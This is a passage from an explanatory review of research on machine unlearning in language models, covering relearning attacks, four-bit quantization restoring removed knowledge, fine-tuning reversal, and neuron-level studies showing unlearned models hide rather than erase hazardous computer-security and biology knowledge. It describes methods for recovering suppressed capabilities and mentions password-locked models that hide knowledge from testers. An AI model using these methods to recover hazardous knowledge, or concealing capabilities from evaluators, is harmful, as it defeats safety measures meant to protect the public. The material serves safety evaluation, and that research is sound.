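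To find out why related text works, Hu, Fu and colleagues trained a model on lists of common first names in which "Anthony Mark" recurred. They unlearned the lists, then fine-tuned the model on extracts that stopped at "Anthony". "Mark" became more probable again, although the extracts did not contain it. They attribute this to gradient-based unlearning lowering the probability of each token but leaving the association between tokens in place. After the longest relearning run, the model produced the pair in 100 per cent of tests if it had originally occurred seven times per list, in 23 per cent if it had occurred three times, and never if it had occurred once. The relearning text also mattered, with English text ending in "Anthony" giving 100 per cent, English women's names 20 per cent, and gibberish 9 per cent.

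They also tested relearning on WMDP, using general background text that they had checked for direct answers. A judge model rated replies to 70 open questions from 1 to 10. Zephyr averaged 5.92 before unlearning, 1.67 after unlearning with gradient ascent, and 5.2 after relearning. With NPO, the average rose from 1 after unlearning to 5.08 after relearning. Some of this rise may reflect recovered fluency, because the unlearned model sometimes produced broken text, which a judge would mark down regardless of what the model knew. For RMU, relearning worked when the researchers asked multiple-choice questions but not when they asked the model to complete sentences.

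Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) turned this into a benchmark called BLUR, which is unrelated to the BLUR-NPO method. It has relearning texts at three levels of relevance, none of which should contain an answer to a test question. The lowest level is *Lorem ipsum*, a meaningless filler text. The table gives the share of the original model's wording that reappears in the answers (ROUGE-L recall), averaged over three unlearning methods (gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB, which trains the model to diverge from the original on the forget set).

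| Forget set | After unlearning | Filler text | Medium relevance | High relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| WMDP | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Famous people (RWKU) | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.29 |

More relevant text generally raised the score more. Hu, Kale and colleagues write that relearning raised the score for every dataset and method, but on the dataset about famous people, filler text lowered it with all three methods. On the same dataset, text about car brands (medium relevance) raised the score almost as much as text about films and celebrities (high relevance). The text about car brands cannot have taught the model much about these people, so the model either still had the information or had only gone back to its old writing style. Measuring overlap in wording cannot distinguish these explanations, but comparing the model with a reference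 model given the same texts could. BLUR leaves TOFU out of its relearning tests because relevance is hard to grade for invented facts, although a reference model is easiest to make for TOFU.

### Defences that hold up better

Developers of new unlearning methods now try to make them withstand RTT, for example in *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025). *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) first examines why relearning is so easy. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a model's internal representations vary most from one piece of text to another. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation, and many minor ones account for the rest.

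Ordinary unlearning mostly shifts the representations along the dominant directions. Relearning then reverses this shift, often by more than 90 per cent, but does much less to shifts along the minor directions. In a simplified mathematical model, the share of the shift along direction k that relearning reverses is approximately

1 − exp(−c σₖ² T),

where σₖ² is the variance along that direction, T is the number of relearning steps (not the set of facts above) and c is a constant. If cσₖ²T is 3 for a dominant direction, relearning reverses 95 per cent of the shift. For a direction with a hundredth of that variance, it reverses only 3 per cent.

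Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), therefore subtracts the average representation and the dominant directions before calculating the unlearning loss, so that the changes are mostly in minor directions. MCU is added to other methods. The base method in the lower half of the table is MLP Breaking, which trains part of each layer to produce outputs unrelated to its original ones. CIR filters common directions out of the weight updates, and SAM searches for weights at which small changes make little difference. The first figure in each pair is the percentage accuracy after unlearning, and the second is accuracy on V after RTT.

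| Method | Years | WMDP biology | WMDP computer security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68.4 | 64.0 | 57.6 |
| NPO | 27.9 → 63.4 | 25.9 → 66.7 | 23.9 → 57.1 |
| RMU | 33.0 → 64.3 | 26.7 → 49.8 | 28.7 → 54.6 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.0 → 51.5 | 29.9 → 58.8 | 27.3 → 55.8 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 32.7 → 39.4 | 22.1 → 29.7 | 20.2 → 37.2 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + SAM | 26.6 → 36.9 | 25.9 → 31.4 | 26.2 → 28.5 |
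| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 → 30.9 | 22.8 → 26.4 | 25.9 → 31.6 |

With RMU, between 64 and 91 per cent of the original model's advantage over guessing came back, compared with 14 per cent on Years, 4 per cent on biology and 20 per cent on computer security with the MCU combination. The MCU combination's final scores are close to the 31.2 per cent that Deeb and Roger's model reached without having seen the birthdays. General knowledge also stayed within 1.3 points of the original, so widespread damage is unlikely to explain the low scores.

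CIR had already achieved most of this before Xiao and colleagues added MCU, and SAM did better than MCU on computer security. The differences among the best methods are also uncertain because V had only about 29 questions on biology and 41 on computer security. The researchers chose how many directions to subtract partly by the scores after RTT, which favours their method. In a fairer comparison between models with nearly equal accuracy after unlearning, adding MCU still lowered the final score from 38.9 to 32.6 per cent on computer security and from 29.6 to 25.4 per cent on biology. With another model, Qwen3-8B, accuracy on computer security was still 36.4 per cent after RTT.

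A bigger doubt is whether this resistance shows removal. The mathematical model explains why relearning is slow to reverse MCU's changes, but a change can be hard to reverse while the facts remain in the weights. In his post, Roger warns that effective resistance to fine-tuning would undermine the test. His example is a model that reveals hazardous information only after a password. Someone who had the weights but not the password might recover nothing by fine-tuning, and RTT would wrongly indicate removal.

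Xiao and colleagues also tried a second attack, in which they trained the unlearned model to reproduce the original model's internal representations of T. Accuracy on V rose only to 28.7 per cent for computer security and 28.0 per cent for biology. They describe this attack as strictly stronger than RTT, but on computer security it recovered less than RTT, which reached 31.6 per cent, so the low accuracy after this attack is only limited reassurance. The results are good evidence that MCU resists two kinds of fine-tuning, but weaker evidence that it removes facts.

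### Does the test teach the answers?

Feng and colleagues' objection that a test can re-teach the model applies most clearly when the tester fine-tunes on the facts being tested. *BLADE* (2026), for example, fine-tunes unlearned models on the TOFU forget set and reports that both leading methods do worse, but a model that had never seen those facts would also learn them from this fine-tuning.

RTT avoids this as long as T and V are independent. But Deeb and Roger report testing that assumption only on Random Birthdays, which is also the only dataset where two of their three methods appeared to remove the facts. Recovery on the other datasets could therefore have come from overlap between T and V. Overlap is unlikely to explain the result on Years, where accuracy returned nearly to its original level, because knowing the dates of some events would probably help at most a little with others.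 RMU also had a high recovery rate on Random Birthdays, where overlap cannot be the explanation.

Fine-tuning on T could also teach the model the format of the test. Feng and colleagues find that many evaluations rely on spurious correlations, and conclude that current tests may overstate unlearning in some cases and understate it in others. For example, if correct options tended to be longer than wrong ones, a model could learn this pattern from T and use it on V without knowing any of the facts. Retraining the original model as well, as Deeb and Roger do, only partly controls for this, because that model already knows most of the answers and gains little from the pattern. A reference model that never learned the facts would gain as much from it as any model without that knowledge could, so its score on V after RTT is a better baseline. The birthdays check provides this baseline for one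 dataset, but getting it for facts learned in pretraining would require a model trained from scratch without them.

### Effort and speed

How much of the removed information a tester recovers depends on how many training settings they try. Deeb and Roger attacked a model protected by RepNoise, which is meant to make harmful fine-tuning difficult. They tried more settings than they did for the other methods, and the model reached the same accuracy as the original model did after fine-tuning. A claim that a model withstood RTT therefore means little without a description of how extensive the search was.

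Poor recovery can also mean that unlearning broke the model. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) ran a relearning attack on eleven unlearned versions of a Llama model. Versions whose general behaviour had collapsed regained little accuracy on WMDP, while the RMU version, which had changed mainly on the target subject, regained 27 points.

Some testers measure how quickly the forgotten facts return. Deeb and Roger object that this usually has no baseline, because a model also needs only a limited number of steps to learn facts that are new to it. Suppose an unlearned model relearns 90 per cent of the TOFU forget set in 30 steps. This looks like hidden knowledge, but if a reference model needs 35 steps, most of the speed comes from knowing how TOFU answers are written. If the reference model needs 300, the unlearned model very probably had a head start. (The step counts are invented.)

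*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) makes this comparison on TOFU. Models unlearned with its method, DareU, relearned more slowly than those unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO, but faster than a retrained model. By this standard, DareU left some of the information in place.

An unlearned model can also relearn more slowly than the reference model. *UNO* (2025) gave unlearned image generators a few examples of the forgotten class and counted how often they produced it again. Generators trained on handwritten digits produced the class less often than a generator retrained without it, while those trained on faces produced it more often. *UNO* treats the first result as resistance to relearning. But a generator cannot contain less information about a digit than one that was never trained on it, so unlearning probably made the digit harder to learn. That may help against an attacker,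 but it is not evidence of removal. Each result comes from a single run with 128 images, so small differences may be chance.

### Users who cannot change the weights

Most chatbot users have no access to the model's weights and can't fine-tune it on half of a forget set. But some providers sell fine-tuning as a service, and Hu, Fu and colleagues note that this could let a user carry out their attack without access to the weights.

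The test is also useful where nobody can fine-tune the model, because an untried prompt might bring out facts that RTT shows are still in the weights. But Deeb and Roger concede that safety may not require removing the information if it is hard enough to reach. A provider that keeps the weights private and offers no fine-tuning could still keep a promise about what its users can obtain, even if its model fails RTT.

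The test cannot be used for some hazardous capabilities. Deeb and Roger give the example of unlearning how to write code, where it is hard to find two sets of examples such that learning one does not help with the other. In his post, Roger suggests treating a skill as a collection of facts, such as the syntax of a programming language, and removing those facts. A tester would still have to find pieces of syntax that reveal nothing about the rest.

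## Compressing or further training the model after unlearning

A tester or an attacker might deliberately fine-tune a model on half of its forget set. Deployers also change a model's weights, but for reasons unrelated to the removed material, when they compress the model, fine-tune it on their own data or carry out the next deletion request. There is good evidence that compression to four bits per weight can bring back removed information, but the evidence on further training is harder to interpret.

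### How rounding can undo unlearning

Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits. Quantization uses fewer bits by rounding each weight to one of a small number of evenly spaced values. Four bits allow 16 values, and shrink a model with eight billion parameters from about 16 gigabytes to about 4. With N bits, the rounded weight is

Q(w) = Δ × round(w ÷ Δ), where Δ = max|w| ÷ 2^(N−1).

Δ is the step between neighbouring values, and max|w| is the largest weight, ignoring signs, in the block being rounded.

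Suppose the step is 0.02, and unlearning moves a weight from 0.113 to 0.118. Dividing by the step gives 5.65 and 5.9, which both round to 6, so both values become 0.12 and the change disappears. With eight bits instead of four, the step would be 16 times smaller, at 0.00125. The values would become 0.1125 and 0.1175, and the change would remain.

Unlearning tends to make small changes to a model's weights because developers want to protect its other abilities. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, note that three common benchmarks use learning rates (which set the size of each training update) of at most 0.00001, a tenth to a thirtieth of typical rates for ordinary training. They write that a change must exceed the full step between rounded values to show up after rounding, which is slightly too strong. If the step is 0.02, a weight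 that moves from 0.108 to 0.113 crosses the boundary at 0.11, so its rounded value changes from 0.10 to 0.12. *QUAIL* (2026), which proposes an unlearning method designed for quantization, more accurately describes the loss of small changes as probabilistic. If weights are spread evenly between boundaries, a change of a quarter of a step disappears about three quarters of the time.

### What came back at four bits

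Zhang and colleagues tested this on the two datasets of the MUSE benchmark, BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels, using models with seven billion parameters. They applied unlearning to the models, then compressed them without further training. To measure verbatim recall, they gave a model the start of a passage and scored how closely its continuation matched the original wording. To measure knowledge, they scored its answers to questions about the text. They also compressed MUSE's reference models to four bits.

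The table shows verbatim recall of the novels and knowledge of the news articles. Two of the methods add ordinary training on the retain set, and the other two add a KL penalty for departing from the original model's predictions on that set.

| Model | Novels, 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | News, 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 | 63.9 | 66.4 | 54.4 |
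| Reference | 14.3 | – | 13.6 | 33.1 | – | 36.0 |
| Gradient difference | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 | 28.9 | 26.9 | 50.1 |
| Gradient ascent + KL penalty | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 | 27.1 | 29.0 | 50.9 |
| NPO + retain-set training | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 | 46.1 | 44.2 | 51.4 |
| NPO + KL penalty | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 | 36.6 | 37.2 | 53.7 |

Eight-bit compression made little difference, but four-bit compression undid most of the unlearning. Before compression, the model unlearned with gradient ascent and a KL penalty reproduced slightly less of the novels than the reference model did. At four bits it exceeded the reference model by 62 points, which is 86 per cent of the original model's excess at the same precision. Guessing and general damage cannot explain this, because the reference model went through the same compression. (Another table in the paper gives 23.8 instead of 13.0 for this method before compression,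 but the rise is large either way.)

According to Zhang and colleagues, these four methods left an average of 21 per cent of the targeted knowledge in place at full precision and 83 per cent at four bits. The 83 per cent figure seems to be relative to the compressed original model, which scores lower than the uncompressed one. The four-bit scores for verbatim recall and knowledge average about 62 per cent of the uncompressed original's scores. None of these percentages subtracts what the reference model could produce, so the comparison in the table is more informative.

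In some cases, compression restored less. Models unlearned with gradient difference recovered little verbatim text from the novels, and those unlearned with NPO and retain-set training had kept much of the news knowledge even before compression. On RWKU, a benchmark about famous people, compression raised the NPO model's question-answering score only from 36.1 to 42.7, compared with 76.4 for the original model. The model unlearned with gradient ascent and no protection for the retain set scored zero on MUSE at every precision, but it also scored zero on the material it was supposed to keep.

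Two widely used rounding procedures, GPTQ and AWQ, use sample text to limit rounding errors, but they did not prevent recovery. After unlearning by gradient ascent with a KL penalty, the news knowledge score was 49.3 with GPTQ and 49.8 with AWQ, almost the same as the 50.9 with plain rounding.

Compression also reversed the damage from unlearning. With the same method, the score on retained news rose from 23.1 to 45.8, close to the compressed original's 48.2. A deployer who checked only whether compression had harmed the model would see an improvement and might not look further.

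This improvement also helps to choose between two explanations. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, argue that unlearning leaves the model in a narrow region of possible weights, where any small disturbance can undo the forgetting. They approximate the effect of a disturbance d on the loss L as

L(W + d) ≈ L(W) + g·d + ½ dᵀHd,

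where g is the gradient at weights W and H describes how sharply the loss curves around them. This may be part of the story. But a disturbance in an arbitrary direction would be unlikely to repair the model's other knowledge, so the simpler explanation, that rounding brings the weights back towards their original values, fits the results better.

### Unlearning that survives compression

Developers can make larger changes to the model's weights during unlearning so that compression erases fewer of them. Zhang and colleagues' defence, SURE, uses a learning rate ten times higher, but updates only the parts of the model that respond most strongly to the forget set. With gradient ascent and a KL penalty, SURE reduced verbatim recall of the novels after four-bit compression from 75.6 to 16.4, close to the reference model's 13.6. But it also reduced retained knowledge from 51.3 to 35.5, compared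 with 62.0 for the compressed reference model. When SURE was combined with gradient difference, the score on a truthfulness test fell from 35.1 to 0.2 even before compression. Zhang and colleagues describe SURE as very sensitive to its settings.

Wang and colleagues instead round some of the weights during unlearning, so that unlearning takes place under conditions like those the model will later be used in. They choose weights for which the forget-set loss is sharply curved relative to the retain-set loss, and update only the layers that matter most for forgetting. Across the four methods in the table above, the four-bit news knowledge scores ranged from 28.3 to 34.3, all below the reference model's 36.0. Verbatim recall was 3 to 4 points above the reference model's. By these measures the defence worked quite well, although retained knowledge was only 31.6 to 38.9, against the reference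 model's 46.5.

The defence was less effective with other rounding procedures. With AWQ and GPTQ, the news knowledge scores for the two methods tested were between 36.9 and 41.0. Wang and colleagues have no reference model compressed in those ways, so it is unclear how much of these scores reflects retained information. Their results for undefended models repeat Zhang and colleagues' numbers, so they should not count as a replication.

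Other developers also report some success:

- *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) freezes the original weights and concentrates the unlearning in small added matrices called adapters. The resulting changes are large enough to survive four-bit rounding. With NPO and retain-set training on the novels, the compressed model's usefulness score rose from 50.2 to 58.1.
- *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports a four-bit knowledge score of 28.8 on the news articles. This is 9.4 points higher than before compression, but still below the 36.0 that Zhang and colleagues measured for the reference model.
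- *KUDA* (2026) found no consistent recovery on MUSE or WMDP at either eight or four bits, though some general ability was lost at four.

Compression therefore doesn't always restore the unlearned information. But these results come from the methods' developers, and a low score after compression can also result from damage to the model. With the adapter approach, if the developer distributes the adapter as a separate file, anyone who leaves it out has the original model.

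### Training on something unrelated

*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (Dang, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) cites two earlier studies in which unlearned knowledge returned after fine-tuning on unrelated tasks. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence here, classifying forgetting by the damage it causes and whether fine-tuning reverses it.

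Xu and colleagues call forgetting catastrophic if accuracy falls sharply on the retain set as well as the forget set. They call it reversible if brief fine-tuning returns accuracy on the forget set almost to its original level. The ideal result is irreversible and non-catastrophic, meaning that the target information stays gone and the model otherwise still works. They do not set numerical thresholds for these categories, saying that the thresholds depend on the method and the task.

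One experiment used gradient ascent to unlearn scientific abstracts and computer code from Yi-6B, a model with six billion parameters, in 100 successive requests. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9 per cent to zero. The table shows the model's accuracy on the same set after it was fine-tuned on varying amounts of text from three sources.

| Amount of text, relative to the forget set | Forget set itself | Retain set | Unrelated text |
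|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.28 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 30% | 75.77 | 11.24 | 6.48 |
| 60% | 77.13 | 45.24 | 38.83 |
| 100% | 79.20 | 75.86 | 65.66 |

The model could not have learned the contents of the forget set from the unrelated text, yet fine-tuning on that text restored over four fifths of the original accuracy. This shows that a score of zero can be temporary, but it is unclear how much of the 65.66 per cent comes from forget-set information that had only been suppressed. Xu and colleagues class this unlearned model as catastrophically damaged, and fine-tuning on almost any text might help a broken model to predict text again. A working model that had never seen these abstracts would also predict parts of them correctly, and the experiment has no such model for comparison.

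Much of the paper's other evidence for reversibility comes from fine-tuning on the forget set, which would teach the material to any model. Some models then had higher accuracy on the forget set than the original model. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning had helped the model organise its knowledge. A simpler explanation is that the extra training raised the score, and giving the original model the same training would test this.

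Xu and colleagues also describe a case in which forgetting mostly lasted. They combined gradient difference with WAGLE, a technique that restricts unlearning to the most influential weights. After 50 requests, they fine-tuned three models on unrelated text.

| Model | Forget set: original → unlearned → fine-tuned | Retain set: original → unlearned → fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B | 78.9 → 27.8 → 31.5 | 65.5 → 51.4 → 53.5 |
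| Qwen3-8B | 78.3 → 48.5 → 53.2 | 63.0 → 56.5 → 59.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.4 → 42.6 → 49.8 | 63.5 → 53.5 → 56.2 |

Fine-tuning restored between 7 and 21 per cent of the lost accuracy on the forget set. Xu and colleagues call this "seemingly irreversible" and non-catastrophic, although Yi-6B lost more than a fifth of its accuracy on the retain set. They did not fine-tune these models on any of the forget set, so the results are evidence about ordinary later training, not about an attacker. The tests of the defences in the previous section, such as minor component unlearning, were harder because the fine-tuning data came from the same subject as the removed facts.

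### Signs inside the model

Deployers would find it useful to know before any fine-tuning whether forgetting is likely to reverse. Xu and colleagues look for signs of this in the model's internal representations. They compare the dominant directions that principal component analysis (PCA) finds, the overall pattern of similarities between inputs, and how sensitive the predictions are to each weight. They also calculate a single summary, the mean PCA distance:

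D = (1/L) × Σᵢ ‖pᵢ(U) − pᵢ(O)‖.

L is the number of layers, and pᵢ is the average position of layer i's representations on the plane formed by the original model's two most dominant directions. D is therefore the distance between these positions in the unlearned model U and the original model O, averaged over all layers.

After 100 unlearning requests with gradient ascent, two versions of Yi-6B seemed from their accuracy to have forgotten nearly everything, but their values of D were far apart. The version trained at a high learning rate had an accuracy of 0.05 per cent on the forget set and a D of 133, while the one trained at a lower rate had an accuracy of 9.1 per cent and a D of 11.5. Fine-tuning on the forget set raised accuracy to only 2.1 per cent in the first model but to 80 per cent in the second. The high learning rate had damaged the first model so badly that it could not relearn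 the text.

The same distance can mean different things for different methods, however. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, a model unlearned with gradient ascent had a D of 2.6 and recovered to 77.2 per cent, while one unlearned with NPO had a D of 1.3 and recovered to 43.6 per cent. Xu and colleagues claim only that D predicts recovery when the amount and source of fine-tuning data are fixed. Even then, a large distance may indicate that the model is broken rather than that the information was removed.

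### One request after another

Deletion requests arrive over time, so a developer may run unlearning repeatedly on a model that has already changed. Each request also changes which reference model the unlearned model should be compared with. After the tenth request, the right reference is a model trained without the material in all ten, including any that was in the retain set for earlier tests.

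Xu and colleagues' results for NPO show how hard it is to find a learning rate that works for many requests. The original Yi-6B's accuracy was 78.9 per cent on the forget set and 65.5 per cent on the retain set. After 100 requests at the lowest learning rate, accuracy on the forget set was still 78.3 per cent, so almost nothing had been unlearned. A slightly higher rate lowered it to about 50 per cent, but accuracy on the retain set also fell by 13 points. At the highest rate, accuracy was 71.6 per cent on the forget set and 59.4 per cent on the retain set after six requests, and about 38 per cent on both after 100, so most of the drop came after the sixth request.

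A developer also needs to know whether a later unlearning request can bring back material removed under an earlier one. Dang and colleagues list successive unlearning among the ways forgotten knowledge has returned, citing the work that introduced MUSE. An average over all requests could hide this, because one person's details might return while the average kept falling.

Successive unlearning requests can make forgetting more resistant to compression. When Xu and colleagues compressed a Yi-6B model to four bits after 100 requests with gradient ascent, its accuracy on the forget set stayed at zero, probably because the accumulated changes to its weights were larger than the rounding step. But the same model's accuracy rose to 65.66 per cent after fine-tuning on unrelated text, so passing a compression test is not evidence that forgetting will survive further training.

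Merging models can also weaken the changes made by unlearning. Engineers sometimes combine the skills of two models that started from the same original by averaging their weights. If only one of the models went through unlearning, averaging halves those changes. In the earlier example, averaging 0.118 with an unchanged 0.113 gives 0.1155. We can't tell from this calculation how much information would return, because half of a change may be enough to keep a fact from appearing.

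### One checkpoint at one precision

A forgetting result therefore applies only to the weights that were tested, at the precision used in the test. If a developer published only the 16-bit Harry Potter result for gradient ascent with a KL penalty, the report would be accurate, but many users might never run the 16-bit model.

Four-bit compression clearly invalidated test results for several common unlearning methods on MUSE, while eight-bit compression mostly left them intact. Fine-tuning on unrelated text has reversed what looked like a complete loss of accuracy, but there was no reference model, so it is less certain what returned. These findings may not hold for other changes or larger models. Zhang and colleagues left out two-bit compression because it harms models too much, and did not test pruning, which compresses a model by setting some weights to zero. Xu and colleagues' largest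 model had 14 billion parameters, and they say that much larger models and production systems still need testing.

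## Looking inside 23 unlearned models

A deployer may not discover that a model still holds supposedly removed information until after compressing or retraining it. Examining the inside of the model could reveal this sooner. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) did this with 23 public checkpoints produced by unlearning methods that target computer-security knowledge. The study comes from a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Shone and Dunlap conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge without removing it. The most quoted result, 14 models out of 23, supports this fairly weakly. Their experiments on how the models withhold answers are more convincing.

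### Scoring by letter and by answer text

The test used WMDP's 1,987 four-option questions on computer security. Testers usually label the options A to D and check which letter the model picks. Shone and Dunlap also ran the test without letters and compared the probabilities the model gave to the full text of each answer, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026).

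For a question q and an answer a made up of the tokens a₁ to aₙ, that probability is

P(a | q) = P(a₁ | q) × P(a₂ | q, a₁) × … × P(aₙ | q, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁).

TOFU's truth ratio uses the same quantity, averaged per token.

One harmless example, with invented probabilities, is a question that asks which port number encrypted web traffic uses by default and offers the options 21, 25, 110 and 443. An unlearned model might give the letters A to D probabilities of 28, 24, 25 and 23 per cent, and so choose A, which is wrong. Without the letters, it might give the text "443" a probability of 40 per cent and each of the other numbers less than 5 per cent, and so choose the right answer.

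The two scores can disagree because choosing a letter takes an extra step. The model has to work out the answer and then find the letter printed beside it, and unlearning may disrupt only the second step. If a model learned to reply "A" whenever computer security came up, it would score about 25 per cent by letter even if it still knew every answer. Jang and colleagues checked which letter had the highest probability regardless of what the model wrote, but that check also depends on letters, so it would not detect the remaining knowledge.

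Scoring by text has a different weakness. A model may rank an answer higher because its wording is more natural or fits the question better. If the correct options are better phrased on average than the wrong ones, a model with no knowledge of computer security will rank them first more than a quarter of the time.

### What 14 out of 23 means

Some of the models scored close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing when their answers were scored by letter. But when scored by text, 14 of the 23 still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions the original model had answered correctly.

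"Most" is a low bar, because a model might keep about half of the original's correct answers without retaining any knowledge of the subject. Suppose the original model answers 50 per cent of the questions correctly, and unlearning erases everything it knew about computer security but leaves its guessing habits alone. The unlearned model makes the same guesses where the original was guessing, and guesses at random elsewhere. It now answers only 25 per cent of the questions correctly, but the original got all of those right too, so the unlearned model has kept half of the original's correct answers. If the original's accuracy is *a*, the share kept is 0.25 ÷ *a*, or about 42 per cent if the original scored 60 per cent.

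Real unlearning probably changes the guesses too, which would bring the share closer to 25 per cent. A reference model that never learned computer security would provide the baseline. Without that baseline, a model that keeps 55 per cent of the correct answers is hard to interpret, while a model that keeps 90 per cent has clearly retained knowledge, and the count of 14 does not distinguish between them.

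The count can also miss models that kept the knowledge. According to 凤凰网, models unlearned with two methods, K-FADE and CUT, ranked the correct answer first only 32 to 47 per cent of the time. If those percentages refer to the same questions, these models are among the nine that the count leaves out. Unlearning had shifted their internal representations of security questions in one common direction. But when Shone and Dunlap removed this shift, the models ranked the correct answer first 72 to 84 per cent of the time. Making the same change for every question is very unlikely to supply hundreds of different answers, so the models had probably kept most of them. The remaining 16 to 28 per cent may be gone, or something else may be suppressing them.

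The 23 checkpoints are not a random sample of unlearned models, so the study does not give a general failure rate. It also does not prove that complete removal is impossible, as the business magazine Inc. Russia points out. Shone and Dunlap did not test whether any of the models could help someone carry out an attack. A model can recognise the right option in a multiple-choice question without being able to do much with that knowledge, and Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) say in *The WMDP Benchmark* that they filtered sensitive information out of the questions before publishing them.

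### Noise and late suppression

To see how the models withhold answers, it helps to know what a neuron does. A language model passes a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, from one layer to the next, and each layer adds something to it. Some of these additions come from neurons. Each neuron computes a single number from the stream, its activation, and uses it to scale a fixed list of numbers that it then adds. In symbols, neuron i changes the stream h to

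h + aᵢ(h) × wᵢ,

where aᵢ(h) is the activation and wᵢ the fixed list. Researchers have often judged neurons by which texts activate them, and found that many respond to several unrelated subjects. In a companion study, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, also looked at what each neuron adds. One neuron in a Llama model responds both to a question about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and to one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the word "John" more probable.

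Shone and Dunlap compared neurons before and after unlearning and found two main ways that the methods lower the score. The methods that did best on the ordinary test behave like a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular trigger, in this case text about computer security. The news site Infobae reports that such text activates certain neurons 20 to 100 times more strongly than before unlearning, while other text still activates them only weakly. The extra activation adds noise that disrupts the calculation of the answer.

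A simplified calculation shows why noise can be so effective. Suppose the useful part of the residual stream has a length of 1, and the neurons add noise with a length of 10 at right angles to it. The next layer typically rescales its input to a standard length, which leaves the useful part at about a tenth of that length. The residual stream may still contain the answer, but later layers can hardly use it. RMU is designed to have a similar effect.

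Models unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO or TAR (a method meant to withstand later fine-tuning) seem instead to calculate the answer in their middle layers and suppress it in the last ones. 凤凰网 reports that neurons which were already active on all kinds of text became 3 to 50 times more active, and up to several hundred times with TAR. This also disrupts how the models handle text on other subjects, so tests of general ability are more likely to detect it.

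The benchmark may favour the backdoor-like methods because its questions cover the subject much more broadly than the limited number of texts in a forget set. A method that erased only the facts in those texts would leave the model able to answer many of the questions, and its developers would probably conclude that it had failed. Noise triggered by the topic lowers the score on all the questions, including those about facts that the forget set never mentions. According to Infobae, Shone and Dunlap similarly suspect that a method that really erased the hazardous information might do badly on current tests, and they suggest separating such knowledge during training.

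### Restoring a few dozen neurons

Shone and Dunlap tested whether the unusually active neurons contribute to the wrong answers or are just a side effect of unlearning. In several of the models, they returned only a few dozen of the roughly 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning, and some of the suppressed correct answers ranked first again. Restoring randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect.

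The random neurons show that partly restoring the original model is not enough by itself. But they are a fairly weak control, because unlearning may have barely changed most neurons, in which case restoring a few dozen random ones would barely change the unlearned model. A stricter control would restore neurons that unlearning changed just as much but that do not respond to computer security.

The restored neurons might instead have contained the answers from the original model, but the companion study makes this less likely. For 15 of 18 test facts, Shone and Dunlap had to change between 44 and 273 neurons before the model lost the fact. If facts about computer security are equally spread out, a few dozen neurons probably don't contain the answers to many questions, although facts can share neurons, as the two Johns do. Putting the same neurons into a reference model would settle this, because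 that model should also improve if the neurons contain the answers.

In the companion study, Shone and Dunlap also interfered with the neurons that help a model recall that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*. The model instead named Jorge Luis Borges, another Latin American writer. This suggests that a model that has lost one fact but kept related ones can give a fluent, plausible wrong answer rather than refuse or produce gibberish.

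### Planting facts in known weights

Nobody knows in advance which weights hold a fact that a model learned from the web, so there is no way to confirm that an inspection looked in the right place. Using another method to locate the fact would only show whether the two methods agree. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by choosing which weights will hold the facts before the model sees them.

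The researchers took 1,200 invented people, with details such as e-mail addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driving licence numbers, and divided them into six groups. They assigned each group its own random 5 per cent of the eligible weights, then further trained two open models, with one billion and seven billion parameters. Training passages about people in a group updated only that group's weights, while ordinary text could update all the weights. Three groups became the forget set and three the retain set, so the details to be forgotten were written into a known 15 per cent of the eligible weights. The tests use only details that the models had memorised.

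To measure how precisely an unlearning method targets those weights, Boglioni and colleagues give every weight a score based on how unlearning changed it. They look at the size of the change, for example, or whether it reverses the change made when the model learned the details. The method's precision is

P(s_in > s_out) + ½ P(s_in = s_out),

where s_in is the score of a randomly chosen weight that holds forget-set details and s_out that of a randomly chosen weight elsewhere. A method that changes weights indiscriminately gets 0.5, and perfect targeting gets 1.

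For e-mail addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO had a precision of 0.515. AlphaEdit and MemFlex, which are designed to locate the right parts of the model before changing them, did no better, even though Boglioni and colleagues scored each method by the rule most favourable to it. For comparison, they built OracleGrad, a version of gradient difference that is given the list of correct weights and can change only those, so its precision of 0.915 is high by construction. The SimNPO model's replies showed almost as much forgetting of the addresses as the OracleGrad model's, so a test of outputs alone would not have shown how differently the two methods worked.

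Boglioni and colleagues then fine-tuned the unlearned models on the details of other people and asked them 200 times about each of 100 people whose details had been unlearned. The AlphaEdit and MemFlex models leaked a large share of the e-mail addresses. The SimNPO model leaked fewer, and the OracleGrad model leaked the fewest. A model could guess some addresses from people's names in 200 attempts, but the OracleGrad model had just as many attempts, so guessing probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

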